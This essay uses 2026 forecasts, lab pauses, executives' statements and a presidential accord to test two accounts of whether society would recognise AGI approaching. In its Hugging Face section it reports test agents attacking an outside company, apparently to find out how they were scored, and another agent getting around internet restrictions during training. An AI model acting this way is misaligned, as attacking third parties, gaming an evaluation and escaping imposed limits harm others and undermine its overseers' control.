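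In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to take 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems that the top mathematics journals would publish. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts (cited in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of them came with computer-checkable proofs, and that OpenAI admits the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge which results are important, but the 2045 forecast already looks very late.

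A median can also hide how much experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. So although the typical expert underestimated AI, many individual experts did not.

The surprises also don't show that the forecasters' AGI dates are too late by a similar amount, because most were in mathematics and other computer work with easily checked answers, and few were in robotics or the wider economy. A forecaster who keeps underestimating benchmark scores should move her AGI date earlier, but by much less if she shares Barnett's view of benchmarks.

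### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) quotes an expert as saying that events inside the leading companies now clearly affect everyone outside them.

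The incident is strong evidence of danger. Suppose an observer had thought there was a 10% chance that the companies couldn't reliably contain the agents they tested, and that such an attack was 20 times as likely if they couldn't as if they could. She should now put the chance at about 69%.

The attack is much weaker evidence that AGI is near. Companies train AI heavily on hacking, where a computer can easily check whether an attempt worked, so AI could become excellent at it long before it could do most other jobs. The attack still required many agents to work for a long time without people directing them, which is somewhat more likely if AGI is close. If the same observer thought such an attack was 1.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it doesn't, she should raise a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 to 27%.

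The attack was a warning shot only in the looser sense of the term, since it was far from a global catastrophe.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A few days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused training again, this time more broadly, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses are better evidence of concern than a statement would be, because delays are expensive for a company racing its competitors.

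### Employees, executives and the president

Some people at the AI companies began to speak much more bluntly. In early September, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Klainerman collects several of the responses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly shared the concern and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

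These are mainly statements about danger, but those with deadlines also imply something about timing. If Hubinger thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within ten years, he must think it has at least that chance of becoming powerful enough to do so by then. Williams's figure implies at least a 70% chance within three years, under his condition. Irving's 50% has no deadline in the sources above, so it implies nothing about when AGI will arrive.

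The possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself has also become easier to discuss. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them at every task. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes such rapid self-improvement seriously, and its more than twenty signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

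On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had started to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

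An executive risks very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down when nobody is required to. The promise about evaluators is more meaningful, because outsiders can see whether a company has kept it. But evaluators can only report what a company is doing, and Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace would need rivals or governments to cooperate.

President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports that he repeated the message on 29 September. That same day he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, which no court can enforce, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

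Concern persisted into November, but development had not slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace than the current one and 34% a faster one. The two surveys' samples and questions differ too much to show how far opinion moved. METR estimated that Anthropic, whose chief executive had asked for a slower pace, was advancing about twice as fast as before.

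### Testing the two accounts

Yudkowsky predicted that people would go on disputing the signs until AGI arrived, and they are still disputing them. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI around 2050 if it comes this century, while about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think it is already here. The poll suggests that the problem could be worse than he thought, since people may still disagree about whether AGI exists after it has arrived.

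Grace, however, also expected disagreement. Her account differs in predicting that concern would build in steps, with each person who speaks up making it easier for the next. The events of September fit this well. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, and Altman and Musk supported Amodei within days. People who spoke early did not remain isolated, although they should have if everyone was waiting for an alarm. Opposing camps also formed, as Grace had seen with climate change and Covid.

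The gap between private and public opinion, which also helps tell the accounts apart, seems small. In AI Impacts' confidential survey of December 2024, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 10%. Hubinger, Irving and Williams have given higher figures under their own names. But the most worried people are the most likely to speak publicly, so we can't infer from these three how many of their colleagues are keeping quiet.

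The timing of the companies' actions fits Yudkowsky's account better. OpenAI had published evidence of rapid progress for months without stopping any training, and it paused only after its agents had attacked another company. If people need a socially acceptable reason to act, a visible accident provides one, even when it is only weak evidence of how close AGI is. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI paused because it had discovered a problem with its safeguards, as any company might after an accident. Amodei's essay is harder to explain this way, because he gave AI's growing role in AI research as a reason, which is evidence that AGI is near.

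The public's response fits Yudkowsky's expectation that any panic would have little to do with when AGI arrives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Yet in an NBC News poll, American voters viewed AI less favourably on balance than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Many worried about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, the risk of extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group.

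Yudkowsky was less successful in predicting that it would become respectable to expect AGI within ten or fifteen years only very shortly before it arrived. In 2023, Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years, and many well-known researchers have since given dates at least as early. If AGI arrives in the next few years, Yudkowsky will have been roughly right. If it takes until 2050, people will have been openly discussing short timelines for more than 25 years.

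Neither account predicted precisely how strong the response would be, so both are consistent with a voluntary accord and two pauses. Binding limits on training, adopted while experts still disagreed about AGI, would favour Grace's view that action can build without common knowledge. If development returned to full speed after every incident, that would favour Yudkowsky's view that warnings don't make institutions competent. It would not be strong evidence against Grace's view, because she is also pessimistic about coordinated action.

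### If AGI arrives slowly

Some critics say Yudkowsky's argument depends on AGI arriving suddenly. He did think there was a significant chance that it would arrive as the atomic bomb did, with few signs visible outside a secret project until the end. If AI instead improves over many years, people will see it write their children's essays, take over parts of their jobs and appear in political scandals. The critics think society could hardly go on as normal through that, and that public opinion would push governments to act well before AGI arrived.

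People have noticed AI's progress. By late 2026, AI was the subject of street protests, opinion polls, a presidential accord and a dispute among the heads of the largest companies. Someone who expected the world to learn about powerful AI from the headlines, as it learned about the atomic bomb in 1945, would have predicted almost none of this.

But Yudkowsky claimed that people would not *agree* that AGI was near, and a slow arrival might make agreement harder. When AI improves a little every month, no month stands out as the time to react, and people get used to abilities that would have astonished them three years earlier. Slow progress also gives people more time to divide into camps and more partly general systems to argue over.

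The objection weakens his advice more than his prediction. Someone who waits for clearer evidence will probably be too late if AGI comes suddenly, but if it comes slowly, she may get useful evidence with years left to act, even though other people still dispute it.
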